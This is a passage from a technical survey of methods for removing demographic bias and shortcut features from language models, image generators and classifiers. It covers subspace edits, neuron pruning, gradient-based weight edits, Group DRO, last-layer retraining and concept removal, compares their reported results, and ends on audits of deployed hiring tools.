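Editing worked less reliably in smaller models. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025), the study that swapped race information between applicants, also tested repairs. Nguyen and Tan had trained a search to find a subspace, or set of directions, that held the race information. For Gemma 2B Instruct, the subspace had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, and they used it at one layer and only at the last position in the prompt.

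Nguyen and Tan measured bias by giving the same applicant profile an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name. They took the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, multiplied it by 100 and averaged it over the profiles. A profile scores 43 if one name gets a different decision from the other three, and 50 if the names split evenly. An average of 13.5 therefore means that the decision depended on the name for 27% to 31% of profiles.

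One edit replaced the subspace's contents with their average over applicants of all races, and the other projected the subspace out.

| Task and edit | Bias score | Asian accepted | Black accepted | Latino accepted | White accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, no edit | 13.54 | 58.00% | 49.75% | 51.75% | 62.00% |
| Admissions, averaging | 5.75 | 59.50% | 62.75% | 61.75% | 57.50% |
| Admissions, projection | 2.60 | 61.25% | 63.75% | 64.50% | 62.25% |
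| Hiring, no edit | 8.55 | 63.75% | 62.00% | 62.25% | 69.50% |
| Hiring, averaging | 5.31 | 66.00% | 67.50% | 67.25% | 66.00% |
| Hiring, projection | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging cut the bias score by 57.5% in admissions and 37.9% in hiring. Projection did better in admissions, but in hiring it reached a perfect score by making Gemma reject everyone. Projecting out 500 random dimensions made Gemma reject everyone in both tasks. Instructions were no safer, since telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its admissions bias score to 19.60, and telling it that ignoring race was "very important" made it reject every job applicant.

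The subspace learned from admissions transferred poorly. When the same information appeared as a bulleted list, averaging cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging lowered the bias score from 22.32 to 4.83, but replacing the whole activation with an average worked about as well. Transfer to hiring looked better, with the bias score falling from 7.28 to 2.67. However, projecting out random dimensions also lowered the score, to 3.95, so much of the improvement may have nothing to do with race.

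These results differ from the CV study's partly because the measures differ. Karvonen and Marks compared interview rates between groups. On that measure, averaging reduced the largest gap in Gemma's hiring decisions from 7.5 to 1.5 points, a much bigger improvement than the one in the bias score, which also counts individual decisions that change with the name but cancel out across groups. In admissions, the largest gap fell from 12.25 to 5.25 points.

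The way each study found its directions might explain the failed transfer, though the measure can't. Karvonen and Marks subtracted averages, without using the model's decisions. Nguyen and Tan's search learned to reproduce decisions under one prompt, and it could use a quarter of the activation's dimensions. A subspace that large could easily include information about grades or the expected form of the answer. Averaging it in another format might then remove differences between strong and weak applicants.

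The position of the edit may matter too. An edit at one layer and position leaves the name readable elsewhere in the text, so later layers can retrieve it. In admissions, replacing Gemma's entire activation at that position lowered the bias score only from 13.54 to 11.94, which fits this explanation. Editing every layer and position leaves fewer ways to retrieve the name.

The CV study also used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, which may represent race more consistently than a model with 2 billion. The bulleted prompt changed the university's acceptance rate from 1% to 20% as well as the format. Testing both methods on one model, with one change to the prompt at a time, would help separate these explanations.

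### Switching off neurons

Neurons are a smaller target than directions. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, searched for bias in the feed-forward part of each layer, where every neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one demographic word, such as "Christian" and "Muslim", and gave each neuron the score

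bias score = average over pairs of |a₁ − a₂|

where a₁ and a₂ are the neuron's average activations for the two prompts. They then set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. The method needs no training and runs on an ordinary consumer graphics card. Unlike DICE, which tested the effect of each neuron before choosing one, it selects neurons by how much they react.

Martra and colleagues measured the results on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Some questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, while others include the information needed. Positive scores mean the model leans towards the stereotype, and negative scores mean it leans the other way. The table shows the scores for religion.

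| Model | Neurons switched off | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Bias moved in both directions, probably because the score ignores the sign of a neuron's effect. Suppose two neurons both react strongly to the demographic word, but one pushes the model 3 points towards a stereotype and the other pushes it 2 points away, for a net bias of 1. Switching off the first changes the bias to −2, while switching off the second raises it to 3.

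The same problem appeared in generated text. After the researchers switched off five neurons selected for race in the smaller Llama model, the model wrote that a police officer approaching a Black man said "I'm going to have to search you" instead of "I'm going to shoot you." But the same edit made a story about a Latino family worse. In the edited model's version, the neighbours started to hate the family when they learned that the family was not white.

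With 5 or 20 neurons switched off, the smaller Llama kept 99.49% of its original performance on average across five benchmarks. Martra and colleagues infer that bias and general ability depend on separable circuits. But they also note that language models can lose a few neurons with little effect, and 20 is a tiny share of this model's 131,072. Switching off 20 random neurons might do as little harm, so the result is weak evidence for separate circuits.

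The ranking also depends on the arbitrary scale of activations, as NeuronFair's did. A better score would measure which way each neuron moves the answer, so Martra and colleagues propose a signed score. They cite a study by Voria and colleagues that selected neurons in BERT by their contribution to a stereotyped answer. In that study, switching off one to three of these neurons consistently made the stereotyped answer less likely.

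### Does one neuron carry one concept?

Switching off a neuron is a precise repair only if the neuron does nothing else. Because of superposition, many researchers have doubted that neurons are this specialized. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang et al.) describes superposition as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. One neuron then helps represent several unrelated features, which sparse autoencoders try to separate.

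Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as autoencoder features do.

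In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it adds "John" in both cases.

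This helps find neurons related to gender or race, but it doesn't make them safe to delete. A neuron that adds "she" after "nurse" may also add "she" after "my sister", where the pronoun is correct. The neuron has one clear function, and the bias lies in when it activates. A repair would have to change when it activates, perhaps by editing its input weights.

Understandable neurons may also be too numerous to edit one by one. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. If stereotypes are also spread across many neurons, deleting one should do little. In *Fairness Pruning*, switching off the neuron that reacted most to religion changed the smaller Llama's overall bias on ambiguous questions by only 0.12 points.

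Larger models may be harder to repair this way. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied how many neurons a model needs for each token, which is a word or part of one. In one model, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons they tested raised the prediction loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

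### Editing weights with gradients

Weight editing can change many neurons at once and doesn't require extra code when the model runs. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) uses gradients to find the change. It takes a sentence such as "Alice explained the vision as best she could", hides the pronoun, and computes how training would adjust every weight to make the model predict "she", then does the same for "he". Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels the adjustments common to both words, such as learning that a pronoun belongs there, and leaves those related to gender.

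A small network then compresses the first gradient g into a single number h and expands it into a prediction of the difference between the two:

h = tanh(w · g + b)

predicted difference = h d + e

Here w, b, d and e are learned. Female and male examples mostly give values of h near opposite ends of the range from −1 to 1, while unrelated words tend to fall near 0. To edit the model, Drechsel and Herbold choose a value of h and a step size α and compute

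new weights = old weights + α (h d + e)

They try 240 combinations of h and α. The best one makes "he" and "she" about equally likely while keeping both words probable and the model's general language ability high.

Drechsel and Herbold tested seven language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, and ranked methods on two bias benchmarks. The table shows average ranks for gender, scaled so that higher is better, along with the change in two measures of language ability. INLP is an older method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the information the probe uses.

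| Method | Rank for low bias | Change in language score | Change on SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADIEND and INLP together | 0.88 | −0.39 | −1.72 |
| INLP | 0.67 | +0.10 | −0.82 |
| GRADIEND | 0.46 | −0.73 | −0.63 |
| LEACE | 0.36 | −0.49 | −1.71 |
| GRADIEND, deliberately female-biased | 0.36 | −0.75 | +0.41 |
| Original model | 0.17 | – | – |

The combination ranked best, which suggests that editing weights and activations removes partly different things. But the ranks don't show how much bias remains. A model that the researchers had deliberately biased towards women also ranked well above the original, so moving away from the original model's bias can improve these scores without making the model balanced. One of the two benchmarks measures associations in embeddings, which often fail to predict bias in applications.

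Racial and religious biases were harder to reduce. The edit for Asian and White improved the average rank from 0.44 to 0.58 but lowered the language score by 5.45 points. The edit for Black and White ranked below the original models. Drechsel and Herbold blame less carefully controlled training sentences, in which "Christian" could be a name and "black" a colour. Each edit also covers just two groups, so it can't fully remove a bias involving a third.

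Changing weights doesn't necessarily remove information more thoroughly than changing activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined methods that edit weights to make models forget hazardous knowledge. In tests on cybersecurity knowledge, most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Gonen and Goldberg's result for word embeddings gives reason to expect that such edits would hide bias in the same way.

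### Editing features in image generators

For image generators, fairness often concerns a set of pictures rather than one decision. Suppose a model draws 90 men and 10 women when asked for 100 pictures of doctors. Moving every picture to the midpoint of a gender direction might produce 100 androgynous faces. Balancing the set requires moving some pictures towards the female end of that direction and leaving the rest unchanged.

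*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) introduced DiffLens, a method for finding features suited to such edits in diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps. DiffLens applies a sparse autoencoder to the model's activations, uses gradients to estimate how much each feature influences a chosen attribute in the picture, and selects the most influential ones.

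The researchers applied it to Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, and to P2, which generates them without a prompt. Every step of image generation uses the same autoencoder and features, so the search needs to run only once per model. The method ranks features by influence rather than by the size of a reaction, which Fairness Pruning relies on. However, a gradient describes the effects of small changes, and a large edit may have different effects.

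A feature that changes apparent gender may also change age, hair or clothing if these were correlated with gender in the training pictures. A developer should therefore check those attributes as well as image quality. If a repair made all the women look young, counting the men and women in the edited pictures would not reveal it.

### When a model needs to recognise race

Most of these repairs assume that a model will be fairer if race or gender affects its activations less. *Aligned but Blind* provides evidence that this assumption doesn't always hold. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training. They asked directly whether the models agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative traits. They also asked the models to pair "black" and "white" with such words, without mentioning race.

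| Test | Before alignment | After alignment | Result without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a biased statement | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

The words "black" and "white" can mean colours or races. To find out which meaning the smaller 8B models represented, Sun and colleagues copied the words' activations from the pairing prompts into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned model shifted the answer towards colour, while those from the base model did not strongly favour either meaning. The researchers suggest that alignment taught the model to avoid racial stereotypes, but that it does so only when it represents the topic as race.

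If so, making race more prominent should reduce the bias. Replacing the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered biased pairings in the aligned 8B model from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning its early layers on 431 examples that treated the words as races lowered biased pairings to 42.3% and agreement with biased statements from 61.1% to 11.5%. After this fine-tuning, the model failed to give a clear answer in 3.7% of responses, up from 0.7%. When the fine-tuning covered all layers, it failed to do so in 16.8%.

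Some of the paired words may reflect associations with colours rather than people. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. They also didn't erase race by projection, so the study gives only indirect evidence of what erasure would do.

The benefit of making race more prominent doesn't contradict the CV results, because the tasks differ. The model can make a fair interview decision without recognising the candidate's race, but a fair response to the word-pairing prompt may depend on noticing that the words could refer to people. The word-pairing result also changed when prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake. The aligned 70B model then linked the Black names to negative words only 38.5% of the time, a lean in the same direction as the hiring gaps.

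Erasing an attribute is also the wrong repair when the task needs it. A model without gender information can't reliably connect "she" to the woman in a sentence, and a hate speech filter has to recognise which group an insult targets. In the car insurance example, removing group membership would prevent the model from correcting for a group's preference for red cars.

A less obvious failure occurs when groups differ in the outcome the model should predict. Among the first lender's applicants, 40% of group 0 and 28% of group 1 would repay. Suppose an activation is 1 for everyone who would repay and 0 for everyone else. The original paper on the method, *LEACE* (2023), gives a version for known group membership that subtracts each group's average and adds back the overall average, which is 0.34 here. Applicants who would repay then have an activation of 0.94 in group 0 and 1.06 in group 1.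 With a cut-off of 1, the lender would approve all of these applicants in group 1 and reject all of them in group 0, although their original activations were the same.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts this kind of global erasure with a constraint applied separately within each category of the task. For the lender, that means making the groups' averages equal among people who would repay and among people who would default. The original activation already meets both conditions, so the lender should leave it unchanged. The lender needs reliable repayment labels to check this.

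## Repairing classifiers with and without bias labels

Many repairs for classifiers need bias labels, which record the group or shortcut feature of each example. Collecting these labels takes work, and is impossible for a shortcut that nobody has noticed. Some researchers use evidence from inside the network instead. They mostly test their repairs on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA.

### Why average accuracy misses the failure

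*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, water or land.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
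| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network can classify most of these images correctly by using the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, which reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% on its worst group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images, so a network could get all of them wrong and still be 98.8% accurate.

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The standard network was 94.8% accurate on average and 41.1% on its worst group. The shortcut is a person's sex, so the dataset bias is also a demographic bias.

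### Training for the worst group

Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise the maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g)

The groups are the four combinations of label and shortcut, so every training image needs a bias label. The algorithm gives each group a weight q and updates it during training:

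q_g ← q_g × exp(η × loss_g)

It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and uses them to set how strongly each group's examples change the network. For example, if two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, a step size η of 1 changes their weights to 0.27 and 0.73.

This did not work at first, because large networks can memorise their training images. The standard Waterbirds network got every training image right, including all 56 waterbirds on land. When every group's training loss is close to zero, Group DRO has nothing left to correct. On CelebA, Group DRO and standard training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

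Group DRO worked once Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation by penalising large weights or stopping training early. With a strong penalty, it reached 86.7% accuracy on CelebA's worst group, while standard training with a similar penalty reached 37.8%. After further tuning, Group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

Balanced sampling alone could achieve most of that improvement. Ordinary training that sampled every group equally often reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% without balancing. Neither repair uses evidence from inside the network.

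### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on backgrounds may still have learned to recognise birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) investigated this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with weaker and stronger correlations between bird type and background, then tested them on birds against a plain grey background.

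| Training birds on the matching background | Worst group, natural backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The third network was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background, yet it recognised birds on a grey background about as well as the first. It had the features it needed, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

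Suppose a network's score is bird + 3 × background, where each feature is 1 for water and −1 for land, and a positive score means waterbird. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the network misclassifies it. On a grey background, the background feature is 0 and the score is 1, so the network classifies the bird correctly. Changing the two weights to 3 and 0 would correct the errors without changing any earlier layer.

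Deep feature reweighting (DFR), a repair by Kirichenko and colleagues, discards the last layer of a trained network and freezes the rest. It then takes held-out images with bias labels, keeps equal numbers from each group and trains a new last layer on their activations. This takes minutes on one graphics card.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. This is about as good as Group DRO, but DFR needs no bias labels for the training images. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on both datasets because the shortcut helps on the usual mix of images.

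The network still encodes the background after this repair but uses it less. A new last layer can also bring a bias back, as it did when Orgad and colleagues retrained their occupation classifier on the original data.

DFR can only work if the earlier layers have kept the right features. The Waterbirds networks were first trained on a large general image collection, which may be the source of many of their bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit stacked above a harder picture. When the harder picture was a car or a truck and the digit matched the label in every training example, the new last layer could not fully recover the harder feature. It could when the digit did not match the label in 1% of the examples.

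In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024), Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy significantly on several benchmarks.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data. Earlier research had suggested that it helps even when the two are equally unbalanced. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both training and retraining while keeping the amount of data fixed. The retrained networks also performed close to whole networks trained at the held-out ratio, especially on Waterbirds and on CivilComments,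 a dataset of online comments.

Most of DFR's improvement therefore comes from the balanced data. Retraining a single layer on a small amount of this data is enough because the network already contains the features it needs.

Some methods balance the data without bias labels. AFR, one that Hill and colleagues examined, weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. The network makes most of its mistakes on minority groups, so this weighting makes those groups count more.

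### Finding the shortcut from the network's mistakes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to repair a network without bias labels or retraining. The method needs only held-out images with ordinary class labels, such as "waterbird".

It starts by splitting activations into concepts. For each class, it takes the images that the network assigns to that class, cuts them into patches and records each patch's activations just before the final layer. It then approximates every activation as a sum of ten concept vectors:

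a ≈ u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + u₁₀w₁₀

None of the numbers can be negative, so concepts can add to an activation but can't cancel each other. People can interpret a concept by looking at the patches where its coefficient u is largest. On Waterbirds, one concept showed open water and another showed dense vegetation.

The next step is to find out which concepts would correct the network's mistakes. For each misclassified image, the method moves the activation in the direction that reduces the loss L,

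a′ = a − d × ∇L(a)

with a large step size, d = 20,000. It sets any negative values to zero and splits the result into the same concepts.

Suppose the network mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird. The image already contains a waterbird, so the step mainly adds the missing water. If the network mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird, the step removes the water. A concept's bias score is the average of two rates:

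score = ½ × (net share of missed members that gain the concept + net share of false alarms that lose it)

If 80% of the missed waterbirds gain the water concept and 70% of the false alarms lose it, the concept scores 0.75. Vitry and colleagues treat any concept that scores above 0.55 as biased.

With two classes and a linear final layer, the gradient always lies along the difference between the two classes' final-layer weights. A concept therefore gets a high score if the final layer weights it towards a class, but the examples of that class that the model misses lack the concept and the examples it wrongly assigns to the class have it. In effect, the method searches for the kind of misplaced weight that DFR corrects.

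To repair the network, the method subtracts the biased concepts from each new activation, rescales the result to the activation's original length and passes it to the final layer. As a control, Vitry and colleagues removed the same number of random concepts.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Without the biased concepts | 63.8% ± 4.0 | 53.8% ± 4.1 |
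| Without random concepts | 43.7% ± 8.5 | 45.4% ± 17.9 |

The control makes the Waterbirds result convincing. The comparison is much weaker on CelebA, because the effects of removing random concepts varied so much. The concepts flagged there, which included hair shape, lips and eyes, correlated only slightly more with sex than other concepts did (0.16 compared with 0.12). Vitry and colleagues suggest that small patches can't capture sex as a single concept.

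The repair failed on coloured digits, where worst-group accuracy fell from 31% to between 15% and 30%, depending on the held-out images. Colour and shape may have shared the same concepts. Applying the method to a network trained without the colour shortcut lowered worst-group accuracy from 88% to between 76% and 82%. A developer should therefore confirm that a network is biased before using this repair.

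The next table compares the method with the two repairs that use bias labels.

| Repair | Images that need bias labels | What changes | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and held-out | Whole network | 63.7% → 91.4% | 47.8% → 88.9% |
| DFR | Held-out | Last layer | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| Gradient method | None | Activations only | 45.9% → 63.8% | 43.4% → 53.8% |

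The Waterbirds results are not directly comparable, because Vitry and colleagues used an 18-layer network and the other studies used 50-layer networks. Before repair, DFR's network was already more accurate on its worst group than the 18-layer network was after repair. Both repairs raised worst-group accuracy by about 18 points, but DFR removed 72% of the worst group's errors, compared with 33% for the gradient method.

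CelebA allows a fairer comparison, since all three studies used 50-layer networks with similar starting points. DFR gained 41 points on CelebA, and the gradient method gained 10. CelebA is also a better test of working without bias labels, because Vitry and colleagues chose their settings partly by using the known backgrounds in Waterbirds, then applied the same settings to CelebA.

Other repairs without bias labels also change how a network uses its existing features. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) adds a linear transformation after the frozen layers, while *NeuronTune* (2025) intervenes in the network's internal decision process and retrains the last layer.

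### Keeping only part of a network

If a biased network already contains the right features, switching off some of its parts might leave a fairer one. Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, attached a switch to every weight before the final layer. They kept the weights themselves frozen and trained only the switches, minimising

J = task loss + γ × I(b, b̂)

Here b is the true value of the shortcut feature, such as a person's sex, and b̂ is the prediction of a small extra classifier that takes the last hidden layer as input. The mutual information I measures how much knowing b̂ reduces uncertainty about b. The switches start with continuous values, so that training can adjust them gradually, and become strictly on or off by the end.

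Nahon and colleagues trained the switches on balanced data with bias labels. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 87.1% with about half the weights switched off. On digits whose background colour matched the label in 99% of training images, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 97.8%. When the colour matched in 99.9% of images, accuracy reached only 22.3%, probably because the original network had learned too little about the digits' shapes.

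Reducing bias sometimes made the network less accurate overall. In a test with two background colours, accuracy on images where neither colour matched the digit rose from 7.7% to 35.9%, but accuracy on images where both matched fell from 100% to 34.6%. The average over all four groups fell from 58.9% to 36.4%. Accuracy became nearly equal across the groups mainly because the network got much worse at the easy images.

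De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) removed the need for balanced data in *Bias In, Bias Out?*. Their method, BISE, trains switches for whole neurons and filters on the original biased data. It still uses bias labels, because it weights each example by the inverse of its group's size. With ten digits and 99% of images in their digit's usual colour, an image in an unusual colour counts 891 times as much as one in the usual colour.

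BISE raised accuracy on an unbiased CelebA test from 76.5% to 89.7% while removing 68% of the network's parameters. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 59.6% to 80.4%, matching the published figure for Group DRO. However, BISE needed a validation set to choose the best switches for this result, and reached only 67.9% without one.

De Moura Matos and colleagues also tested which part of the training objective mattered, using the digits with a 99% colour match.

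| Training of the switches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No switches (original network) | 88.9% |
| Task loss only | 91.9% |
| Task loss and information penalty | 91.1% |
| Reweighted task loss | 96.0% |
| Reweighted task loss and information penalty | 96.1% |

Reweighting the data accounted for most of the improvement. The penalty on shortcut information inside the network added only 0.1 points of accuracy, although it helped BISE remove more of the network.

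These results support DFR's finding that biased networks contain useful features. They don't show that the bias was in the parts BISE removed, because choosing which neurons to keep is a form of training, and here it used data balanced by reweighting.

De Moura Matos and colleagues also tried BISE without true bias labels. They trained a second network for one pass through the data, expecting it to learn the shortcut first, and used its predictions as the bias labels. Accuracy on CelebA reached 87.5%, but this is the average of their three best runs.

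### Asking people which features are relevant

Reweighting can't help if no training example breaks the shortcut, because there is nothing to give more weight to. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) designed a repair called SHIFT for this situation. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender and profession predicted the training labels equally well.

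The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, then used gradients to estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's loss. This identified 67 influential features. For each one, they read the texts that activated it most and looked at which words it made more or less likely. They switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, such as those that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies.

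They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned to predict gender. After SHIFT and retraining, it was almost as good as one trained on balanced data, even though its training data contained no labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. Human judgement about the features supplied this missing information.

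Accuracy depended on which features were switched off. Marks and colleagues also used balanced, labelled data to find the 55 features that most influenced the prediction of gender. Switching those off gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.9%, lower than the 76.0% from switching off features chosen by human judgement.

Marks and colleagues tried to repeat SHIFT with neurons but gave up because almost none were interpretable. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2026 studies that found most neurons understandable, because Marks and colleagues counted individual positions in the residual stream as neurons, while much of the later work was on neurons in feed-forward layers.

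SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the shortcut in advance, but this experiment didn't test that advantage. The researchers had created the shortcut themselves, so they knew to look for gender when they judged the features. A stronger test would use judges who didn't know what was wrong with the data. Larger models would also have more features to inspect, and SHIFT can't remove a shortcut that the autoencoders fail to capture.

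### Comparisons on more equal terms

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five repairs on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. Two were Group DRO and DFR. The other three use explanations of the network's decisions:

- P-ClArC finds the shortcut's direction and gives every activation the value typical of images without the shortcut.
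- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to that direction.
- CFKD generates slightly altered images that change the network's decision and adds them to the training data.

The explanation-based repairs generally did better, and CFKD was the most consistent. It was also the only one of the five that didn't need bias labels. One test network was supposed to detect smiles but relied on a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. For such a network, CFKD could supply the missing examples, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark. Its success is therefore also evidence that balancing the data helps, and the network's own decisions help show which examples are missing.

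The comparison may have put Group DRO at a disadvantage, because Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that were already biased. Researchers normally use it from the start of training.

They also tested whether software could replace manual bias labels. SpRAy makes a heatmap of how much each part of an image contributed to a decision, then groups similar heatmaps to reveal the network's different strategies. SpRAy had trouble with complex features and very small groups.

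Small groups also make it hard to choose a repair's settings. If a validation set contains only five images from the rarest group, one more correct answer raises that group's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that having so few examples made this choice unreliable. Many published results avoid the problem by using validation data with plenty of minority examples.

*CHOQOLATE* (September 2026) introduced a classifier that makes its predictions from named concepts, so a developer can remove a known shortcut by setting its weights to zero. Concept removal was comparable on Waterbirds to Group DRO, which uses bias labels, but Group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA. The results for concept removal varied widely because the worst group was small.

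Small test groups also make close rankings unreliable. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 88% on that group has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Group DRO's 88.9% and DFR's 88.3% differ by only 0.6 points.

A developer who knows the shortcut and has labelled examples from every group should usually try balanced retraining of the last layer first. Internal evidence is more useful when nobody has identified the shortcut, or when the data contains no examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. It can also guide balanced retraining. If the concepts behind a bird classifier's mistakes include open water, the developer knows to collect photographs of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

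## What audits of deployed systems measure

Researchers test repairs on datasets such as Waterbirds because they know the shortcut and have a group label for every image. An auditor of a hiring tool already in use rarely knows the shortcut or has a group label for every applicant. The auditor may see only who applied, whom the tool recommended and, for some applicants, their race and sex. Most audits therefore examine the tool's outputs. They compare how often it selects each group, or change the name on an application and check whether the result changes.

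### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Auditors usually summarise selection rates with an impact ratio:

impact ratio = (selection rate of the group) / (selection rate of the most selected group)

In legal terms, a hiring procedure has an adverse impact when it selects one group much less often than another. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. The 80% cut-off for loan approvals comes from this four-fifths rule.

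A low ratio can also arise by chance, so auditors add a significance test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The difference is significant at the 5% level if z is at least 1.96. Suppose a tool selects 58% of one group and 46.4% of another, a ratio of 0.8. With 50 applicants in each group, z is only 1.16. Reaching 1.96 takes about 140 in each group, so an audit of a job with few applicants can easily miss a large gap.

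The ratio also can't explain a gap, which may come from real differences between the applicants, as it did in the lending example.

### Fair on average, unfair job by job

Outsiders rarely see the decisions of a deployed hiring tool. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained almost 4.2 million such decisions from Pymetrics, a company that built screening algorithms for other employers. The data covers 3.4 million applicants, 1,746 positions and 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

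Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each client, Pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database played. Applicants who scored above 0.5 were recommended. The classifiers rejected 41.8% of applications, and Bommasani and colleagues think recruiters were unlikely to reconsider those, since the average position attracted 2,404 applications.

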